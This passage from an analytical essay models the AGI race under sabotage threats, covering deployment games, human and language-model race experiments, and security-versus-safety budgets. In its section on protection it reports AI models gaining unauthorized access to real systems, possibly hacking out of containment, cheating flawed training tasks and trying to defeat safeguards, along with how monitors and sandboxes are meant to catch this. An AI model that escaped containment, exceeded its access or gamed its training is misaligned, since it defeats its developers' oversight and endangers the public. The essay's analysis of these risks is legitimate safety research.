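letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it does not affect the comparison. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however bad the disaster would be. A player with no rival would also take the disaster into account and would deploy only if *V* were greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where both players deploy at an expected loss.

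The region can be wide. Suppose *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and *D* = 20. A player deploys if the prize is worth at least 1.25, even though deploying brings an expected loss when the prize is worth less than 6.25. If the prize is worth 3, a player expects to lose 2.6 by deploying first and 4 by letting the rival deploy.

Mistrust makes this worse. Suppose each player believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability only 0.75. Going first also seems to lower the chance of disaster by five points, which is worth 1 when *D* is 20. This gain covers the investment cost, so the threshold falls from 1.25 to zero. A larger *D* now makes each player more eager to deploy. A project that believes it is more careful than its rival therefore has an extra reason to finish before an enemy can disable it.

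Tan uses the game to argue that nuclear-style deterrence fails in the AGI race. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back keeps the peace, so all the harm a war would do counts against striking first. A first strike is even less attractive if the enemy's weapons would survive to strike back. In the AGI race, a state that holds back only lets its rival deploy. If the deployment succeeds, the rival dominates everyone else so completely that they cannot strike back, and if it fails, it has already brought disaster on both sides.

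That argument covers threats to be carried out after deployment but not sabotage before it, because neither player in the game can attack, delay or damage the other. Hendrycks and colleagues propose such early attacks, so the failure of the second strike does not by itself refute MAIM. But it does suggest why finishing first might seem to offer an escape from the threat, which is when the exposure model predicts the greatest rush.

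Adding an early attack to the game could hasten or delay deployment. If saboteurs hit projects that are still waiting, waiting becomes less attractive and projects deploy sooner. If they hit only a project that is about to deploy, the attack penalizes going first. In the example, an expected loss of 4 from such a strike would raise the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25 and eliminate the region. The penalty works because it falls on only one player and so doesn't cancel out. Tan's proposal relies on the same principle but uses money instead of force. A developer would post a large sum in advance and forfeit it for deploying a system without a safety certificate.

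The game's weak point is its assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys immediately at the same level of safety. Waiting therefore never adds any safety. If each side could see that the other was also holding back, both could gain from waiting longer, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do when the danger is high enough.

Sabotage could push a project into the suicide region, where it launches at an expected loss, but only if the race was already very tight. In the basic exposure model this never happens, because losing the race does the project no harm. Suppose instead that a project which loses must live with a technology that the rival launches at the same risk. With *D* equal to *V* and *k* = 1, a project will then launch at an expected loss only if the total hazard, from the rival and sabotage together, is above 2 a year. At that level it expects to last less than six months on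 average. Hazards of 0.25 or 0.5 are far below this threshold, but near the end of a close race the hazard might not be. If the rival's hazard were 1.5, the project would launch at a risk of 43 percent, below the break-even point of 50. Adding a sabotage hazard of 1 would raise the risk to 56 percent.

Tan also considers players that can monitor each other. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can take its time. A laggard that sees the leader close to deployment may launch an unsafe system early to avoid total defeat. Sabotage could cause both reactions at once by giving the attacker a large lead and making the victim the laggard.

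### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave when they are ahead or behind. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

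A player's risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, which supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it made no detectable difference.

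The first of these results is odd because the stakes in the two groups were very different. In a race of average length, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 27 points each in the 60 percent group and only 7 in the 90 percent group, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. The payoff for choosing Unsafe just once may help explain the result. A player who did this against someone who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 7 percent in the 60 percent group and 10 percent in the 90 percent group. The expected payoff is about 100 points in both groups, so the higher maximum risk hardly reduces the temptation to get slightly ahead.

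After seeing these data, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. In a comparison of players' averages, the difference from each of the other groups was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). Regressions that account for how paired players influence each other don't show a clear difference.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which Fernández Domingos and Han did after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead went with 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, and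 each step behind with correspondingly higher odds. That estimate comes from a regression that controls for each player's first move, and its *p*-value of 0.048 is just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Without that control, the estimate shrinks and the *p*-value rises to 0.113.

Even this pattern applies only after both players have chosen Safe. After choosing Unsafe, leaders are estimated to be slightly more likely than laggards to do so again. Regressions that pool all these situations show no sign that laggards take more risk. Players who choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Including a player's first move makes the laggard effect look stronger, perhaps because that move is a rough measure of how bold the player is. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causes. The experiment has not established that falling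 behind drives unsafe development, though that is a reasonable hypothesis to test next.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both studies, so this one is not an independent check on the first. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Behavior varied widely from person to person, while most of the models kept to a narrow range.

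The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 percent of the time regardless of position. When Pham and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to play an executive with a strong taste for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. They suspect the reversal has the same cause as the problem in the human data, since a model that often chooses Unsafe will often be in front.

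Instructions affected the models' play far more than position did. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference was almost unrelated to how they played. But a persona is an instruction to behave a certain way, so the contrast is weak evidence about any risk preference the model itself has.

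Language models may also not follow the race well. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model from outside the main group, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. Showing it correct arithmetic for the current round raised its Unsafe choices from 52 to 61 percent. A stronger model would presumably do better, but the study did not run the full test on the seven main models. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the findings add little to the human data on whether laggards cut safety.

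### From falling behind to an attack

Players could not sabotage each other in either study, and those who fell behind did so because they had chosen Safe more often than their opponents. Applying the results to a project set back by an attack is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to think the effect could be either stronger or weaker in that case.

The exposure model supports the inference only if the hazards rise. If they stay constant, a past attack delays the launch but does not change the risk at which the project should launch. If the rival becomes more likely to finish over time, the project should accept more risk, because the delay pushes the last months of testing into a more dangerous period. The project launches at a risk of 33 percent instead of 20 if the rival's hazard has risen from 0.25 to 0.5 by then. An attack could also convince the project that more are coming,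 which would raise the sabotage hazard it expects and have the same effect.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people rushed when a rival did, which may be more relevant here than their result on laggards. An attack is more hostile than rushing, so it might provoke the same response. But the players had no other way to respond. A project that could strike back might do that instead of cutting its testing, and people might choose differently if an attack made them afraid of the rival rather than angry.

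In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in a real race would hurt everyone. Real projects therefore bear less of the harm from their own haste than these players did, yet even the players chose Unsafe more than half the time. However, the players may have been less careful than a real project would be, because they were playing nine rounds for a prize of only £2 and had no engineers or ministers to object.

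Some weapons programmes sped up after enemies attacked them, and their history is closer to a race for dangerous technology than any game is. Still, a better experiment would be easy to design. The organizers could move randomly chosen players back a few steps, telling some that it was bad luck and others that their opponent had done it. Bold players would then no longer be concentrated among the leaders, and comparing the two groups would show whether people respond to the lost ground or to the attack.

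## When resources go to protection instead of safety

A project that expects sabotage can harden itself instead of racing to finish before it happens, but the money has to come from another part of its budget. Adding hardening to each budget in the two-project model shows which spending it replaces.

### Hardening in the budget

Each project now divides its budget of 1 among speed *x*, hardening *h* and safety *s*. Its effective speed is

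*y* = *x* *h*ᵃ.

The exponent *a* measures how much protection matters, since 1 percent more hardening raises effective speed by about *a* percent. When *a* = 0, nothing threatens the project and the model reduces to the earlier one. When *a* = 0.5, a project must quadruple its hardening to double the speed it has left after an attack.

Take the case where losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1). Extra spending on speed raises the chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4*x*), as before, and extra hardening raises it at a rate of *a*/(4*h*). Winning is worth *s*, and a unit taken from safety costs 1/2, so in equilibrium

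*s*/(4*x*) = 1/2 and *as*/(4*h*) = 1/2.

Speed therefore gets *s*/2 and hardening gets *as*/2. Since the three items add up to 1,

*s* = 2 / (3 + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5, safety falls from 0.667 to 0.571, and the chance of disaster rises from 33 to 43 percent. Hardening takes 0.143 of the budget, two-thirds of it from safety and one-third from speed.

The hardening gives neither project an advantage, because it multiplies both speeds by the same number and leaves the odds of winning unchanged. But a project that cut back alone would be worse off. If it moved half its hardening money into safety, its chance of winning would drop from 50 to 41 percent and its payoff from 0.286 to 0.266. If both projects did this, each would still have a 50 percent chance of winning, and its payoff would rise to 0.321.

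For any level of enmity, the formula is *s* = 2 / (2 + *e*(1 + *a*)), which is the earlier η formula with η = 1 + *a*. So the need for protection affects safety in the same way as an attack that makes each extra percent of spending on speed more valuable.

The formula is too harsh in giving a project with no hardening an effective speed of zero, because real projects get some protection free, from distance or from their country's air defenses. If each project had 0.167 of free protection, it would buy none and safety would return to 0.667. A smaller amount would have the same effect as a larger budget. With 0.05 free, for example, safety would be 0.60.

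### Paying for attacks as well

Now let each project also choose how much to spend on attacking the other. If *w* is attack spending, project *i*'s effective speed becomes

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ *h*ᵢᵃ / *w*ⱼᵇ,

where *b* measures how much attacks matter. Only the ratio of the two effective speeds affects the race. Attack spending raises a project's chance of winning at a rate of *b*/(4*w*), and the same steps give, at *e* = 1,

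*s* = 2 / (3 + *a* + *b*).

When *a* and *b* are both 0.5, safety falls to 0.5. Each project spends a quarter of its budget on the fight, split evenly between defense and attack, and its chance of winning is the same as it would be without a fight.

| Case | Enmity *e* | Speed | Hardening | Attacks | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 33% |
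| Hardening only | 1 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.571 | 43% |
| Hardening and attacks | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 50% |
| No threat | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Hardening only | 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.727 | 27% |
| Hardening and attacks | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 33% |

In this formula, a well-protected rival is just as worthwhile to attack as a poorly protected one. In practice, protection might deter an attacker, which would save both sides money, but it could also weaken a threat of sabotage meant to restrain a reckless project.

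### If protection is also a form of safety

Someone who works in computer security might object that the model puts protection and safety in separate boxes. A locked-down data center is harder to sabotage, and it is also harder for a misbehaving AI system to escape from. So let a share φ (phi) of hardening count as safety. Effective safety is then

*S* = *s* + φ*h*.

A unit moved from direct safety work to hardening now costs only 1 − φ of effective safety. The condition for hardening becomes *aS*/(4*h*) = (1 − φ)/2, so the project buys

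*h* = *aS* / (2(1 − φ)).

It hardens more because each unit of hardening now takes away less safety. The total safety it gives up is (1 − φ)*h*, which still equals *aS*/2. Effective safety therefore remains 2 / (3 + *a*) for any φ.

With *a* = 0.5 and no overlap, the project spends 0.143 on hardening and 0.571 on safety. If half of hardening counts as safety (φ = 0.5), the project doubles its hardening to 0.286 and cuts direct safety work to 0.429. At φ = 0.8, it spends 0.714 on hardening and nothing on direct safety work. Effective safety is 0.571 in all three cases.

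Beyond that point there is no direct safety spending left to cut, so further overlap raises effective safety. It gets back to 0.667 when φ is about 0.93 and reaches 0.714 when all protection also counts as safety. In that extreme case, the threat of sabotage makes the race safer than it would be in peace.

This result follows from the chosen formula, in which another 1 percent of hardening always raises speed by the same percentage. If a project needed exactly 0.143 of hardening and gained nothing from more, an overlap of one half would raise effective safety to 0.619, and a complete overlap would restore the full 0.667. Real protection probably falls between these two assumptions about hardening. A second fence adds less than the first, but a project that fears a hostile state can always find something else to secure. How much the overlap raises safety depends on whether managers cut other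 safety work because of it.

### Which measures serve both aims

Insider controls are the clearest case of overlap between protection and safety. A saboteur may be a disloyal employee or an intruder with an employee's password, and an AI system that acts against its developer is in much the same position. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-lead of an industry group on securing AI laboratories, recommends treating the models as a new type of insider threat.

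The AI company Anthropic spent part of 2026 on measures of this kind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two reasons for them beyond the usual fear of theft, which are that the company's own models might hack their way out and that someone outside might turn a model against the company. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights, the values that make up a trained model. It also tightened the sandboxes, or isolated environments, in which its software runs. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, which makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere or for an intruder's hidden program to send data back to the intruder.

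Monitoring can also serve both protection and safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks models' activity for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. A saboteur using a model would have to do some of the same things. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it checks.

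Protection and safety overlap only partly, however, because containment makes a model safer only if it covers the places where the model runs. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models got online through a configuration mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment, so the company's own defenses were not involved. Anthropic's effort that spring to strengthen its security had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organizations.

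Containment also does not change what a model tries to do. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. This was safety work that would not stop a saboteur. And containment may contribute less to safety as systems improve. Thiergart thinks no design could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely and expects containment only to gain time. If so, φ would fall as the danger grew.

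Backup power, spare transformers and dispersal mostly protect against sabotage without making a dangerous model any safer. Dispersal could even reduce safety, since Thiergart warns that complexity gives attackers more ways in, and each additional site is another place a model could get out. Underground sites, which nuclear programs have used, also do little for safety beyond making access easier to control.

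Some protection gets in the way of safety work. According to Thiergart, strict compartmentalization, in which people see only the part of a project they need, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". These would presumably also affect safety researchers who have to examine a whole system. Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability while it secured the test environments. OpenAI also left many workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments, but it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move. A project under threat could do the same, since giving safety work priority takes little effort and keeps hardening from holding it up.

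### How exposed data centers are

The calculations above matter because the evidence suggests that data centers were not hard to sabotage in 2025. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) describes a year-long study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. The researchers visited one data center with former special forces members. They describe an attack that might cost as little as $20,000 and could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year.

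That is $1 in attack costs for every $100,000 of the target's value. The version Perrigo saw omitted the method, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Officials and operators also described an attempted attack on a single component that, if successful, would have closed a similar site for months.

Recovery could be slow because many important components come mostly or only from China, and some have waiting lists of several years. The Gladstone report predicts that China will delay deliveries further if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. A rival that makes the spare parts can therefore prolong the damage without attacking again.

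If attacks are that cheap, they should take up little of anyone's budget, and spending on the contest would go mainly to defense. The middle case in the table, with hardening but no attack spending, would then be closer to reality than the case with both.

Edouard Harris, a co-author of the study, warns that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security. If so, a project would have to pay for protection when it designs a building, years before it knows how serious the threat is. A project that skipped this expense could not add the protection later, and its main remaining response might be to rush.

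Thiergart uses a five-level scale developed at RAND, a research organization. A laboratory at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. Thiergart also predicts in the talk that the incentive for sabotage will rise steeply if China and the United States are equally advanced when AI begins to automate AI research, because a few weeks or months of lost time might then be impossible to recover. The guess and the prediction are one specialist's informal judgments, and the guess predates the 2026 security drives at Anthropic and OpenAI.

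### Who has paid for security so far

The model predicts that two-thirds of the money for hardening will come out of safety. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts suggest that they instead drew resources from product work and model development. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Some researchers left pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) or reinforcement learning (later training by trial and reward) to work on safeguards and security. OpenAI writes that its new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

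In both cases, the company visibly sacrificed some speed and product work, while safety work gained staff. One reason is that a company with customers has a third pool of labor, which the model leaves out. Another is that these companies were mainly worried about what their own models might do, so protection was part of the safety effort from the start. A laboratory that feared a rival's saboteurs might choose differently. The accounts also come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to publicize any safety work they dropped.

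Before the alarms of 2026, laboratories may simply have put speed ahead of security. Former insiders told Gladstone that such a culture had led to weak controls at many laboratories. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also treat underinvestment as the problem in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring theft or sabotage of AI assets as the top priority. The study calls for public investment in security measures that no single company could justify commercially. Several of the researchers work for firms that sell security or monitoring services, a conflict of interest the study discloses.

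In the two-project model, by contrast, projects buy too much protection. Protection in that model only determines which project wins, so both projects would be better off with less of it. Stronger security also prevents theft, and Thiergart points out that a thief can strip the safety training from a stolen AI model. That harms people outside the company, who do not pay for its security. A laboratory could therefore spend too much on staying ahead of a rival and too little on preventing theft. Public money would help with both problems, because projects in the two-project model buy no protection of their own when they get enough for free.

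A project can also slow down to improve both protection and safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to strengthen the security of its model weights and improve alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). No security incident prompted it, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

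Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right, because a company can lose ground to its rivals without much effect on when the technology becomes dangerous. Amodei does not present the delay as a response to sabotage, so it shows that a leading laboratory will sometimes trade speed for security and safety, but not that a laboratory threatened with sabotage would.

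### Hiding the project

Concealing a project takes few resources and protects it from saboteurs, who cannot attack a project they cannot find. But it also hides the project from rivals that might otherwise slow down with it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what happens when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped.

Two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed, and each can stop permanently. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built, though it earns less as its rival pulls ahead. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm is and disappears once both have stopped.

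If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, there is a level of progress that no equilibrium exceeds. At that level, a little more progress would raise a firm's profits by no more, in percentage terms, than the risk of disaster it adds. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race against, will prefer to stop too.

This reasoning fails when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The first firm to stop sees its profits shrink while its rival, unaware, keeps racing and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither firm ever gains by stopping first, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster strikes, though there are still other equilibria in which both stop. If the delay is short, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they pass the ceiling while waiting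 for each other. On average, they overshoot it by an amount at most roughly proportional to the delay.

In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, firms can keep racing forever only if they detect a rival's stop at a rate below 1/15, which means an average delay of more than 15 years if the unit of time is a year. The delay has to be this long because the disaster hazard is 1 a year for as long as anyone races, so a firm will stop for even a slim chance of ending the race. With a 15-year delay, the chance that its rival notices the stop before disaster strikes is only 1 in 16. If the hazard were 0.6 a year, the critical delay would fall to seven years.

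A laboratory is unlikely to hide a halt for that long, so overshooting seems the more realistic worry. In the same example, the expected overshoot is at most about 15 days if the average delay is one day, and at most about 32 days if it is two. The actual overshoot could be much smaller. The general bound no longer applies when the average delay is above about 20 days.

Neither firm in this model can sabotage the other, so the effect of hiding from saboteurs is an inference. A project that hides its progress also hides its pauses, so its rival will keep racing for longer after the project stops. A project that expects this has less reason to stop. Concealment would then reduce safety even if it cost no money, an effect the budget model cannot show.

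The effect of a project's secrecy depends largely on what it hides. Saboteurs need to know where the computers are, while a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know whether the project is training a more advanced model. A trusted inspector could report on the training without revealing the location. Announcing a pause may not be enough to convince rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement, and a commenter asks whether the company had merely reached a natural break between training runs. Evaluators with the same access as employees, which Amodei's essay also supports, could answer that question if rivals believed them.

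Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might be irrational and never stop. In their example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, both firms stopping together at the start is an equilibrium. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when the delay falls below about seven months. A small increase in openness between very distrustful rivals could therefore make things worse, even if a large increase would help.

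### What a safety warning gives away

A project that warns others of a danger it has found may unintentionally reveal its progress. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had discovered serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders fix the flaws, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this dilemma.

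In the model, a laboratory finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it as a warning. The warning doesn't directly show how advanced the laboratory is, but advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so a rival that reads it suspects that it is behind. The proof of danger gives the rival a reason not to hurry, but the rival sometimes speeds up if its fear of being behind outweighs that reason.

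Advanced laboratories lose most when a rival speeds up after a warning, so they stay silent more often. This limits how often the rival speeds up. If it did so after every warning, so few advanced laboratories would give warnings that a warning would no longer indicate enough progress to justify speeding up.

Ding illustrates this with invented numbers. A public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that responds by speeding up raises it by 4. Among laboratories that have found a danger, 18 percent of the advanced ones publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, so on balance warnings still reduce accidents. But when Ding raises the benefit to a laboratory of publishing a warning from 4 to 7, more laboratories publish them, the rival speeds up every time, and warnings make accidents more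 likely.

Suppose a hostile state, separate from the commercial rival, attacks laboratories that publish warnings, and only advanced laboratories have much to lose. If the benefit from reporting is 4 and the expected loss from attack is 1, advanced laboratories become warier of reporting, so a warning is a weaker sign of progress. The rival then speeds up after only 18 percent of warnings, and both types of laboratory report slightly more often than before. If the expected loss is 3, the rival never speeds up, but only 8 percent of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger report it. A modest threat of sabotage could thus harm openness less than one would expect, although a severe threat would stop most advanced laboratories from reporting danger.

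Ding also tests a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders and lowers the chance of an accident by only 2 points. When laboratories can choose between the two channels, about a third of the advanced ones that report use the confidential one. The rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and nearly a third of all laboratories with evidence of danger now report it. Overall, accident risk falls more than six times as much as with public warnings alone. This result assumes that the rival cannot see the confidential reports. A saboteur choosing whom to attack would want those reports because they show which laboratories have built dangerous systems, so whoever kept them would also need serious protection.

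## When the threat slows projects down

When saboteurs choose their targets based on how projects behave, a project has some control over whether it is attacked. If they attack the fastest projects, a project can protect itself by slowing down. Unlike hiring guards or building bunkers, slowing down also frees money that the project can spend on safety. How much the threat slows a race therefore depends on which observed behavior triggers sabotage.

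### Damage that grows with speed

In the two-project model, suppose that the share of its speed a project loses equals the share of its budget that it spends on speed. A project that spends a tenth of its budget on speed loses a tenth of that speed, and one that spends half loses half. Effective speed is then

*y* = *x*(1 − *x*).

Spending more on speed still helps, up to half the budget, but it also draws a heavier attack. A project that raises its speed spending from 0.25 to 0.30, an increase of 20 percent, gains only 12 percent in effective speed. The elasticity η is (1 − 2*x*) / (1 − *x*), which is always below 1, and the earlier formula for safety becomes

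*s* = (2 + *e*) / (2 + 2*e*).

At *e* = 1, safety rises from 0.667 to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls from 33 to 25 percent. At *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 20 to 17 percent.

| Attack on both projects (*e* = 1) | Share of speed lost | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.667 | 33% |
| Damage grows with speed | 25% | 0.75 | 25% |
| Same fraction lost at any speed | 25% | 0.667 | 33% |
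| Same amount lost at any speed | 25% | 0.60 | 40% |

In equilibrium, each of the three attacks cuts each project's speed by a quarter, so someone who saw only the damage could not tell them apart. They differ in how much a project would have lost if it had gone faster or slower. Speed-triggered damage also helps when the winner is picked by the difference rule instead of the ratio rule. With luck set as before, it cuts the chance of disaster from 33 to 12 percent.

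A threat that comes regardless of behavior gives a project no incentive to slow down. Slowing down lowers its chance of winning, and it gets nothing in return if the attack comes anyway. In the exposure model, a blind sabotage hazard of 0.25 a year cut safety work from 19 months to 13. If saboteurs instead ignored projects that were still testing and struck only a project that tried to launch at a risk above 10 percent, a project would have to test for nearly 28 months to stay within that limit. The delay would lower its expected payoff by about 5 percent because its rival might finish first. It would accept that delay if launching early carried even a 6 percent chance of a strike that ended the project.

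So a weak threat with the right trigger can do more for safety than a strong one without it. But to use that trigger, outsiders would have to know how risky a system still was at launch, which even its builders may not know. A project's speed is easier to observe, and its size is easier still. A trigger based on size alone would not help in the two-project model, because a project's total budget is the same however the project divides it. Such a trigger would expose a large computing cluster that ran safety experiments to the same threat as one that trained a more powerful system.

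### A limit on speed

Saboteurs could also announce a limit on spending for speed and sabotage only projects that exceed it. Suppose the limit is 0.2 of the budget, again at *e* = 1. If both projects comply, safety is 0.8 and each has a payoff of 0.40. One project could raise its payoff to 0.42 by spending 0.29 on speed while its rival stayed at 0.2, so the limit would not hold without a threat. If sabotage reduces the speed of a project that exceeds the limit by 11 percent, the gain disappears.

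Stricter limits require threats of greater damage. Holding both projects at 0.1 requires that a project lose 41 percent of its speed if it crosses the limit, and holding them at 0.05 requires a loss of 66 percent. As the limit nears a complete halt, the required damage approaches the whole project, because a project that complies has almost nothing left for saboteurs to destroy.

The threat must also be more severe if saboteurs might miss a violation. With the limit at 0.1, an attack that ended the project would deter violations even if saboteurs caught only 16 percent of them. An attack that halved the project's speed would work only if they caught at least 73 percent. False alarms weaken any threat, because a project has less to gain from complying if it expects to be attacked anyway.

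The two kinds of trigger lead to different losses. A limit that works never has to be enforced, so neither project loses anything to attacks. If damage grows with speed instead, the projects don't need to agree on a limit, but the attacks must happen, and each project loses a quarter of its speed even in equilibrium. The attackers also have to pay for the attacks, which could cancel the gain in safety if the money came from the same budgets.

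### Why nobody wants an early lead

Contest theory suggests that rivals might attack the fastest competitor even without announcing any limit, because the leader is most likely to beat them. Gürtler and Münster (2010), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, study how this affects effort in a contest with three players and two rounds. In each round, a player can take one step forward at no cost and can also pay to push one rival back a step. Everyone sees the positions between rounds. The player in front after the second round wins the prize, and ties are broken at random.

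Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each attack costs 5. In the second round everyone steps forward, because there is no later round in which rivals could attack them for being ahead. If one player starts that round a single step ahead of two tied rivals, both rivals attack that player, who ends up behind them and wins nothing. Stepping forward in the first round is therefore worse than standing still, even though the step is free. In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster emphasize, nobody moves or attacks in the first round, and each player has an expected payoff of about 28. If sabotage were impossible, all three would step forward in both rounds.

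In a second equilibrium, everyone works in the first round, because a player who stood still could not count on rivals to attack whoever was ahead. Gürtler and Münster consider this equilibrium less plausible, since the leader is the obvious target. Players may also behave differently when they start unequal. When two players begin one step ahead of a third, they concentrate their first-round attacks on the third to get that player out of the contest early.

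Two features of the game make it a doubtful model of safety. First, the players hold back early and all go at full speed in the last round, but in a race for a dangerous technology, caution probably matters most near the end. Second, a large enough lead protects a player from attack. A player who is three steps ahead going into the last round is certain to win, so rivals don't attack. No one can reach that position from a level start in this game, but a real project might. IAPS describes how a small lead could expand rapidly once one group automates AI research. A project that expected this would have reason to rush to build a lead large enough to deter attacks, just as projects have reason to rush when finishing first protects them from attack.

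A threatened competitor can also pretend to be slow. Gürtler and Münster describe Ishida's model of a two-player tournament in which players don't know each other's ability, and strong players hide their ability early on to avoid becoming targets. A laboratory could do the same by delaying the release of systems it has already built. The race would look slower to outsiders, but the danger inside the laboratory would grow as fast as before.

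### Experiments on sabotage and effort

Laboratory experiments mostly support the prediction that people work less when they expect sabotage. In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013), groups of three competed over several rounds. Players who led at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than those who didn't, and the prospect of this appears to have reduced productive work in earlier rounds.

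Carpenter and colleagues (2010) studied a subtler form of sabotage. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey, competitors in the experiment judged one another's work and could damage a rival by underreporting the rival's performance. They did so, and this weakened the incentive to work. Such sabotage discourages people without destroying any output, because it weakens the link between how well they do and whether they win. Proportional damage under the difference rule works similarly, by making each unit of speed worth less.

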